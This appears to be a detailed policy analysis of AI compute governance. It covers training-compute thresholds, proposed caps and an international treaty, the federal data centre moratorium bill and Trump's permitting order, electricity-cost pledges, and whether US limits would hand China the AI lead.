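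The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and this run would use 30 times that. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶, a third of what this run would use. They require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies training models above the same threshold to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

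These thresholds determine which developers must give information to the government or the public, but a developer that complies can still train as large a model as it can afford.

By the same formula, the new export rule is tight. A Chinese company that rented 200 GB300s, the most a data centre could supply without a licence, would need a year to do about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's threshold and about 1.5 times the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek used for its R1 model of January 2025. By contrast, Moonshot could have bought about 21 million chip-hours for $150 million at $7.19 each, enough for 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, although its contract price may have been quite different.

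### Proposals to cap or license training

A cap would forbid training above a set number of operations. Under a licence, a developer would need the government's permission before training, and the government could refuse or set conditions, much as with a discretionary building permit. Officials would only have to count operations to apply a cap, but to decide on a licence they would have to judge how dangerous a model will be before anyone has trained it.

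*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out an early draft agreement that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training above a threshold, either by restricting who can get the hardware or by building limits into it. Export controls would be one of its tools.

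The most detailed plan is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. The table shows how soon the 100 MW site would reach each limit.

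| Limit | Operations | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement: approval and monitoring | 10²² | 4 minutes |
| Draft agreement: ban | 10²⁴ | 7 hours |
| EU AI Act: extra duties | 10²⁵ | 3 days |
| California, New York and the 2023 federal order: disclosure | 10²⁶ | 30 days |

To prevent secret training, the agreement would also ban groups of more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would take 18 days to reach the lower limit, for monitoring, and about five years to reach the upper limit, for the training ban. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule but could not easily break the training ban.

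Such clusters would be hard to find, because sixteen chips fit in two ordinary servers and draw about 20 kW, while satellite analysts miss many sites below 100 MW. Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, power use, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips, at least at first, because nobody yet has a reliable way to check their use remotely. Countries that broke the agreement would face sanctions, and the coalition could go further to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this doesn't exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures.

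### Better methods and heavier use

The number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when Biden signed the order in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. Distillation can reduce the number further, because a developer who trains on another model's answers gets some benefit from compute that isn't counted in its own total.

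This erosion matters less for disclosure laws than for a cap. California's law is mainly meant to gather information from the leading developers, who will probably keep using far more than 10²⁶ operations as chips improve. A cap is supposed to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's reach, so the limit would have to fall as methods improved. If the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years and would eventually be low enough to cover ordinary home computers.

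Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better training methods as well. They say this is normally a bad idea but see no alternative, since capabilities would otherwise keep improving under the cap. Their own figures support that point. But a ban on research is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because methods can spread in conversation. It would also give governments a reason to watch thousands of scientists, a drawback that Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their draft.

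Training thresholds also don't count the compute used to run a model. Many recent models give better answers when they run longer on a problem, so a company could make one more capable without further training. Once a dangerous model exists, a training cap doesn't stop its owner from running it. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments would then have to control use as well, which would be more invasive, and they give this as a reason to stop early.

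Limits on chips avoid this gap. The November export rule limits the number of chips available to Chinese companies, whether they use them to train a model or to answer customers' questions. But such a limit also restricts harmless uses. The exemption for recommender systems is meant to allow one of them, but it works only if officials can find out what the chips are used for.

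## Two opposite federal policies: the moratorium bill and faster permits

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the federal Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. The bill would limit chip exports and bar companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed legislation that met a long list of conditions. The Trump administration has taken the opposite course since July 2025, when the president ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for AI data centres and offer federal land for them.

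### What the bill would stop

State bills on data centres rarely mention worries about AI, but the federal bill begins with them. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", along with technology executives' predictions of mass job losses.

A site counts as an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also counts, whatever its purpose, if it has more than 20 MW of capacity and can either deliver 20 kW to a single rack or cool its hardware with liquid. The GB300 rack described earlier draws 135 kW and uses liquid cooling, so any large site built for current AI chips would qualify. A national laboratory's large, liquid-cooled weather-forecasting supercomputer would also qualify, because the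 bill lacks the exemptions for research and medical care in New York's order. Splitting a project into small sites wouldn't exempt an AI company, since the definition sets no minimum size for sites that develop or run AI models at scale.

New York let projects with complete applications continue, but the federal bill would halt work on half-finished buildings the day it became law. Servers already delivered to a 1 GW site would lose about $330 million in value for each month they sat idle.

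The bill also bans "upgrading" without defining it. Its definition of a data centre includes server racks, so replacing old racks with faster ones could count as an upgrade. If such replacements were banned, American computing capacity would eventually shrink, because AI servers last about five years. Otherwise, companies could add a lot of compute without new buildings. If NVIDIA's claim about its Vera Rubin chips is right, a 100 MW site that replaced its GB300s with them could do roughly two to three times as much training.

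Under either reading of the bill, developers could keep training new models at existing sites, but the bill would still limit growth far more than any state measure. Power at the largest site has been doubling every ten months. At that pace, a one-year halt would leave the site with less than half the power it would otherwise have had.

### The conditions for building again

To end the pause, Congress would have to pass one or more laws under which the federal government approves AI products before release. The laws would also have to include policies to prevent AI from displacing workers and to ensure that the public shares in AI companies' wealth. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them. One of the laws would also have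 to state expressly that the moratorium was over.

The pause has no end date. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who leads the House version, blames AI's harms on "the absence of federal legislation to regulate AI" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). That absence is also a reason to expect a long pause, since the bill depends on Congress passing legislation it has so far failed to pass.

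A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of its conditions. But the bill would shift the task of winning votes from people who want a national halt to people who want to build again. Repeal would need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so 41 senators could keep the moratorium in force for years.

Supporters have a reasonable argument for leaving the end date open. A company that faces a one-year pause can wait it out while lobbying against new rules. If it can't build until Congress acts, it has a strong reason to help Congress pass something.

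The number of conditions is harder to defend. Testing dangerous models is unrelated to whether a data centre's electricians belong to a union. Each condition may win support from groups such as unions or environmentalists, but it also gives other legislators a reason to vote no. A senator who favours government testing of AI might still want to keep a state tax exemption, which the ban on subsidies would probably end for new sites. Some conditions would also be hard for any law to guarantee. A data centre's effect on electricity bills depends on how much spare power its region has, and a site that runs on gas would almost certainly fail the climate condition.

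The Data Center Coalition opposed the bill before its sponsors had formally announced it, warning that a moratorium would "limit internet capacity" and "slow critical services", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This objection has some force because the bill's definition covers large, densely packed sites that do no AI work, although companies could still build ordinary air-cooled ones. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), agrees that households shouldn't pay for data centres' infrastructure but calls a national halt "a blunt and economically costly response". Hasan would make developers pay for it instead.

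### The export clause

Sanders's office says the bill would "stop a global race" to automate jobs or build a catastrophic AI, which is the sponsors' answer to the charge that the United States would be holding back alone. From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to ban exports of chips, and of products containing them, for large-scale AI use in any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill requires Congress to pass. The ban would also cover shipments between foreign countries and transfers within them, and it would continue after the moratorium ended.

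The strongest form of the sponsors' argument is that American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the federal government can set terms for everyone who wants them. A state that pauses construction has no such power over its rivals. The federal terms would give other governments a reason to pass safety laws, and those that refused would at least find it harder to expand.

However, if "comparable" meant meeting the whole list, probably no country would qualify at first, including the United States. The European Union comes close in some respects, since its AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test them and report serious incidents. But the Act doesn't generally require government approval before a model is released, and member states can still subsidise data centres.

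Under a looser reading, with prior government review as the main test, China might come closer to qualifying than Germany or Japan, because it already makes companies register public chatbots with its internet regulator before launch, partly to control political content. The bill gives the Commerce Department no guidance on how to choose between these readings, so much would depend on the administration in office.

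Under the strict reading, Britain, Japan and South Korea could keep the chips they had but buy no new ones from American companies for large AI projects. They couldn't easily turn to Huawei, whose planned output is small compared with Chinese demand. This could seriously damage American diplomacy, because Washington needs the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and they would have less reason to help if it treated them the same way as China.

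The clause could also move American investment abroad. If France passed comparable laws before Congress did, an American company could install chips there while the ban on building at home continued. The sponsors might accept that outcome because the site would operate under the kind of safety law they want, but the computers and the models on them would be in a foreign country.

Chip designers would lose most of their customers at once, because American buyers couldn't build and most foreign buyers couldn't import.

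### Support after the midterms

When Sanders introduced the bill, the Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A week later, Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that a House committee would soon vote on data-centre energy bills, none of them a moratorium.

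In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and data centres were an issue in many races. Voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres and supported some form of restriction in all but one, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). On 17 November, a group of House Democrats and members-elect urged Congress to pass the moratorium bill. They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, and Chellie Pingree, who is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports a national moratorium.

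A few days earlier, Josh Hawley of Missouri had become the first Republican senator to call for a data centre moratorium. But his spokesperson told Merino (2026), in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*, that it should last until Congress guaranteed "no rate increases". That is the only condition, and it concerns electricity bills and would not address AI safety or jobs. Hasan distinguishes between "a coalition demanding accountability and one prepared to halt construction nationally", and there is much more evidence for the first.

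The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects a similar proposal but told Edwards it was unclear how much support it would have. President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would require two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all voted. The new majorities are more likely to use the threat of a pause to bargain for stricter rules on costs and disclosure.

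### The order to speed up permits

President Trump signed the permitting order on 23 July 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI work, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that supply them. A project qualifies for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 MW of demand, or if it protects national security. Four cabinet secretaries can also add other projects.

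Federal agencies normally have to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The order directs them to create more "categorical exclusions", which exempt types of action that don't usually cause significant harm. It also presumes that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't give the government enough control to require a study. A 200 MW site costing $6 billion could receive almost $3 billion in federal loans or grants without the money itself triggering a review.

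Several other parts of the order aim to save time. Officials may publish review schedules for qualifying projects on a public dashboard, where delays would be visible. Wildlife agencies are to assess the effects of ten years of common construction work in a single analysis, rather than repeating it for every site. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is to change air, water and toxic-waste rules that slow construction, and the Army Corps of Engineers is to consider a standard nationwide permit for work in wetlands.

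The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on the same day, sets out the wider strategy. It supports faster permits and a larger electricity supply, and calls for exporting American AI systems, including the hardware, to allies. The moratorium bill would stop most of those exports.

Faster permits can come with conditions. President Biden's January 2025 order, which Trump's order revoked, also offered federal land for AI data centres, but it expected developers there to bring new clean power and to evaluate the national-security risks of the models they built. Trump's order has no equivalent requirement, so a developer can qualify without testing its models for dangerous abilities.

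Outside federal land, the order affects only part of the permitting process. It can't make a county change its zoning, and it doesn't override New York's pause on state permits. Its greatest effect on private sites may come from changes to federal air-pollution standards, which states apply when they issue permits.

### What the administration had delivered by late 2026

The largest project with published details is at Paducah, Kentucky, where the federal government once enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a 1.8 GW campus that the investment firm Brookfield will develop as part of a private investment of more than $100 billion. The energy company NextEra plans 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries to support the campus. The department expects 8,000 construction jobs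 and 600 permanent jobs.

However, the department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, five years after the announcement, while the fastest large private sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The Kentucky Public Service Commission also has to approve the power agreement, so even a campus on federal land depends on a state regulator.

The department has announced a similar partnership at its Portsmouth site, near Piketon in Ohio, but its plans at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, have stalled. It promoted two sites there in October 2025 and invited proposals. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department was not accepting proposals and had shifted its attention to Kentucky and Ohio.

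The EPA has so far mostly published information. In a July press release, the EPA (2026) listed a web page on air permits, a map that shows which agency issues each permit, and a tool for finding polluted industrial land to reuse. These may save a developer some weeks of research, but they don't shorten a review. Companies have built very quickly since the order, but they were already doing so before it, and shortages of turbines and grid connections still hold them back. So the order has probably had little effect on total construction to date.

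### Attempts to override state limits

Putting data centres on federal land is one way for the administration to avoid local objections. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) reported that officials wanted to speed up AI development and overcome growing local opposition. A federal law that pre-empted (overrode) state rules would apply much more widely.

The House passed such a measure on 22 May 2025, as part of a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing most rules on AI. The Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argues that it would also have blocked local limits on AI data centres. The Center is a progressive advocacy group with an interest in the broadest reading, and a court might have decided that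 noise and land-use rules regulate buildings rather than AI systems. No court ruled on this, because the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

In December 2025 President Trump tried again to limit state AI laws, with an order calling for a national law that would override many of them. The proposed law was to leave state laws on data-centre infrastructure in place, apart from general permitting reforms. This exemption matters because many Republicans also want their towns to be able to refuse a data centre. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July 2026 that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums, Newsweek reported.

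### Promises about electricity bills

The administration has tried to reduce this opposition with promises about electricity costs. On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to build, bring or buy new power supplies for their data centres, pay for all grid upgrades those sites require, and pay for the power and equipment whether they use them or not. They also promised to hire and train local workers and, where possible, to share backup power during shortages.

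In July the White House extended the pledge to 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, according to Boak and Daly's *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Associated Press, 2026). At the signing, President Trump predicted that household bills would "actually come down" and told the governors and executives to win over their communities: "You can't fight it. You have to go with it." The consulting firm ICF, however, estimated that rising electricity demand could increase monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, according to the same article.

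If companies keep their promises, the pledge would deal with two of the main risks to households: paying for upgrades and paying for equipment that a data centre never uses. But it is not binding, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty unless a utility contract or state rule contains the same terms. In Ireland, by contrast, the grid operator can disconnect a data centre that misses its renewable-energy target. Even if companies keep their promises, a data centre that opens two years before its new power plant can raise prices for everyone else in the meantime.

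Paducah is an early example of what the pledge might produce. The capacity of its planned gas plants exceeds the campus's demand by 11%, well below the 30% to 70% margin the IEA calculates for a data centre relying on its own plants. If a large turbine went out of service, the campus might have to draw on its batteries or the regional grid. The Department of Energy still expects the project to have spare electricity for other customers.

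Members of both parties want more than a voluntary pledge. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, wants Congress to turn the pledge into law, as Everett (2026) reported in *Britt*. The table compares the main federal proposals.

| Proposal | Sites it covers | What it would do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Signatories' data centres | Companies pay for their power and grid upgrades | In effect, but voluntary |
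| Ratepayer Protection Act | Data centres | States must consider standards for dividing electricity costs | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |
| GRID Savings Act | 150 MW or more | Data centres must cover their grid costs | Proposed |
| GRID Act | New sites of 20 MW or more | Data centres must supply their own power off the grid | Proposed |
| Moratorium Act | AI work at scale, or dense sites above 20 MW | No building or upgrades until Congress passes new laws | Proposed |

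The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act in September. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said it would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing (Howland 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). A Senate Democrat then blocked it for not going far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*). Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, called it "toothless", which is fair because a state could consider its standards and reject them all. President Trump said he would have signed the bill.

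### What each side assumes

The bill's sponsors think AI could do great harm before Congress has rules to prevent it, so they would accept a large and certain economic loss to gain time. The administration considers delay the greater danger. Lee Zeldin, who runs the EPA, said in July that "the global race for AI is underway, and America must win it". In the administration's view, the government can deal with electricity bills and local complaints while companies build. The order leaves the safety of AI models to other policies.

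Neither policy fits its supporters' own timeline very well. If dangerous AI is only a year or two away, a moratorium on new data centres does little about the models companies can already train, and the federal review that might catch a dangerous AI product would have to wait for Congress. A campus that opens in 2031 will come too late to affect the AI race if it is as close as supporters of faster permits say.

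The two sides also disagree about whether rivals would stop. The bill's findings quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as open to slowing down or pausing AI development. But both men would support this only if other countries did the same, while the bill would stop American construction first and then use chips to pressure everyone else. The administration assumes that China would continue regardless.

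Yet the bill would be harder on China than the administration has been. It would end licensed sales of H200 chips to Chinese buyers unless China passed comparable laws. Data centres in Malaysia couldn't buy new American chips to rent to AI developers from China or any other country unless Malaysia had such laws too. But the bill couldn't stop China from making its own chips.

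## Would limits at home hand the lead to China?

American politicians who reject a pause argue mainly that China could keep building. On the day Senator Sanders introduced the moratorium bill, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the idea "idiocy" that would give China an edge, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). The Associated Press reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag" to China. In Reason (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute suggested calling the bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act".

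Others make the same argument about much smaller measures. When New York paused permits for large data centres, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the policy "backwards" and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, warned that "China wins" (Bennett, 2026, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*). In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, urged the government not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, arguing that restrictions would hand the field to China (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). These companies would profit from lighter rules, but they could still be right.

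The slogans rest on a serious argument with four premises:

1. Compute drives AI capability. A country with more of it can train better models, run more experiments and serve more users.
2. Limits on data centres at home reduce the country's compute, because a chip is useless without a building and electricity.
3. China is close enough behind, and can build fast enough, to catch up while the United States holds back.
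4. A Chinese lead would do more harm than the limits prevent. China's government could use the best AI for weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance, and other countries might find the lead impossible to reverse.

The argument counts against a particular measure only if all four hold for that measure. For example, an electricity tax that barely changes national compute can't give China the lead, however dangerous that lead would be.

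### Compute, chips and power

The compute and chip figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and related studies. The power figures come from a letter OpenAI sent to the White House in October 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

| | United States | China | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute installed since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Customs records and China's own production |
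| Share of world AI compute owned at the end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | Chip sales, without smuggled chips |
| Output of the leading chip designer in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | Chip sales for Nvidia, memory supplies for Huawei |
| New power capacity in 2024 | 51 GW | 429 GW | Maximum output of new power plants |

Smuggling makes the Chinese compute figures uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute there, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records suggest the flow was large. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving. The table omits chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

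The chip estimate is firmer. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number, and each is far less powerful. (The 600,000 chips that Bloomberg reported earlier were all of one model, the 910C.) Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of its estimates. Google's chips widen the gap between America and China. Broadcom, which helps to design them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

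The power figures somewhat overstate China's advantage. Most of its new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce much less than their maximum output. Even at a fifth of that maximum, one year's additions would supply about 86 GW, more than four times the capacity of the 96 large AI sites in Epoch AI's database. Factories and households will use much of this power, but China is still unlikely to run short of electricity for AI.

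### Plenty of power, too few chips

Developers plan nearly 90 data centres in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with abundant wind power and no public opposition, according to *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), China Money Network's summary of a CNN report. In Virginia, by contrast, the developer QTS cancelled its Digital Gateway project. Hsiao (2026), in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, takes this as a sign that land, power and local consent may now matter as much to American companies as chips do.

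A country's AI compute is limited by whichever it runs out of first, chips or buildings with power. The United States is increasingly short of buildings with power, while China is short of chips. The computers at Huawei's Horinger data centre, also in Inner Mongolia, can draw 170 MW but provide only 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The 100 MW American site described earlier, with 39,000 GB300 chips, would provide about 148,000. Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $20,000 at the American site.

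At Horinger's efficiency, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 GW, which China can easily supply. More power stations would therefore add little to China's compute. Cheap electricity mainly lets Chinese companies put up with inefficient chips. Nvidia's 2026 output would need around 13 GW for the computers alone, and most of that has to come from strained American grids.

American companies are short of data centre space, so a strict national limit on construction would cut American compute sharply, which supports the competition argument. But China can't respond by simply building more data centres, because it already has more space than it has chips to fill, and this weakens the argument.

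That would change if the chips left idle by an American halt could be sold to China. A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute China had at the end of 2025. China would have the electricity to run them, and Nvidia would have a strong incentive to lobby for permission to sell. A national halt would therefore make export controls more important and harder to maintain.

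### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between the two countries' best models range from almost nothing to more than a year, mostly because people measure it differently.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, treats models like students sitting exams of varying difficulty. It assumes that

probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

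and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It can then see when American models reached the same ability. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, some of them unpublished, and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro appeared to be only two months behind. CAISI's result is more credible because it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

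Later models were somewhat closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model released in June matched an American one released six months earlier, and in cyber skills matched one released four months earlier. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on cyberattack tasks in July tests by the American and British governments, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. American models had improved so quickly that the testers judged this large gap to be only about six months.

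Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which every leading model since 2023 has been American. Through late 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Chinese companies now lead among open-weight models, so the gap between Chinese and American models may have narrowed.

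The smallest estimate of the American lead is 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). It is based on scores from Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The percentage means little because Arena's scores, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. If the top score is about 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American model in roughly 56% of comparisons. Most people's questions are also probably too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

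China's lag in months depends on which American model we count from, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose a Chinese model released in September scores better than an American model from January but worse than one from May. It is eight months behind if we count from January and four if we count from May. CAISI avoids this choice by fitting a smooth trend to each country's releases. The timing of the test also matters. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by September, after several American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

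A lag of four to eight months fits most of the careful tests. China is therefore much closer in models than in compute.

### Does more compute produce better models?

The first premise is weaker than it seems. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide doubles about every nine months. At that pace, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute has what its rival had about 25 months earlier, but China's models trail by less than a year.

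Models trained with very different amounts of compute can perform about equally well. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used about 100 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for V3, but the early 2025 versions of the two models scored only about two points apart on Epoch's index, within the margin of error. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart.

Several things could explain why China does so well with so little compute: better training methods, copying, smuggled or rented chips, and the way American companies divide up their compute. Epoch AI finds that the top AI developers use only a small part of the world's AI compute, so the size of a country's biggest project may matter more than its national total. The AI Futures Project once forecast that the leading American project would use 15–20% of the world's compute and a centralised Chinese one 10%. At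 the recent pace, that is a lead of five to nine months, close to the lead testers find in the models. But the forecast assumed that China would pool almost all its compute in one project.

Compute still matters. DeepSeek itself blamed gaps in its V3.2 model's knowledge on a shortage of compute, and a company with few chips can't run its model for many customers. Cutting compute probably slows a country's AI development, but by less than the ratios suggest.

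### What a halt, a tax and a state's pause do to the lead

Suppose a country has five units of compute, its rival has one, and both normally double their compute every year. While both keep building, the ratio stays at five. If the country stops building for a year, it still has five units but the rival has two, so the ratio falls to 2.5. If the pause continues, the ratio falls to 1.25 after the second year, and the rival overtakes in the third.

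The same calculation can be applied to smaller measures. As estimated earlier, a 6% sales tax in every state would cut equipment purchases by 5.7%, and New York's pause might delay up to 390 MW of construction in a year. If 72% of Nvidia's output goes to American sites, the country needs about 11 GW of new capacity a year, and 390 MW is about 3.5% of that.

| Measure, lasting one year | Home compute | Rival's compute | Ratio |
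|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 5.00 |
| One state's pause, half the building moves to other states | 9.91 | 2 | 4.96 |
| One state's pause, none of it moves | 9.82 | 2 | 4.91 |
| 6% tax on equipment in every state | 9.72 | 2 | 4.86 |
| Pauses covering half the country's building, none of it moves | 7.5 | 2 | 3.75 |
| National halt | 5 | 2 | 2.50 |

Taxes and single-state pauses hardly change the ratio. Fetterman's warning that "China wins" is a large exaggeration when applied to New York alone, but it would be less of one if states with half the country's data centre construction copied the policy.

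The illustration also assumes that the rival can double its compute in a year, which China can't do with its own chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Huawei's 2026 output would add about 44%. At that rate, a one-year American halt would reduce a seven-to-one lead to just under five to one, and the halt would have to last more than five years for China to catch up. If imports, smuggling and rented chips let China double its compute every year, it would catch up in just under three years.

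A halt to training would threaten the lead much more than a halt to building data centres. A country that is seven months ahead and trains nothing for a year would end up five months behind if its rival kept its pace. If it only stopped building, its companies could move existing chips from other work to training, and would have a strong reason to do so. The effect on the best models might then take a year or more to appear.

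### Building in allied countries and the Gulf

American companies could respond to a halt by building abroad. In the illustration, if they put all five missing units in friendly countries, the ratio would still be 5 to 1 by ownership but only 2.5 to 1 by location. Which ratio matters depends on whether the United States could rely on those sites in a crisis.

In peacetime an American company could use a site in Norway much as it uses one in Ohio, though the host government could cut off its power or seize the equipment. War is a further risk in the Gulf, where OpenAI and its partners announced a 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi in 2025. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could slow data-centre construction and disrupt the Gulf's investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't derail the worldwide build-out. A company that moved to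 the Gulf to avoid delays from American permit rules would risk a missile strike on its site.

Moving construction abroad would also take years. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, Europe will have only about 2 GW of AI data centres by the end of 2026. That would rise to almost 21 GW by 2031 if developers complete most of their announced projects. To absorb a single year of American construction, Europe would have to build more than five times what it has now. Much of the compute lost to a long national halt would therefore take several years to replace.

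Relocation still weakens the claim that China would gain what the United States gives up. Companies would look for a friendly country with spare electricity, as some did when Singapore paused new data centres and they moved to Johor. China would gain from American sites abroad mainly if its companies could rent them or its spies could get into them, and both are easier in some countries than in others.

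### Keeping the lead with chip controls

One reply to the competition argument is that the United States can slow construction and stay ahead, as long as it keeps advanced chips from China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doesn't advocate a pause, but his research supports part of this reply. His paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* states flatly that Huawei can't catch Nvidia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also argues that controls on chipmaking equipment prevent China from making AI chips at scale.

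The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch AI. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei plans to get around its weaker manufacturing by stacking layers of circuits, but this method won't reach its AI chips until 2030.

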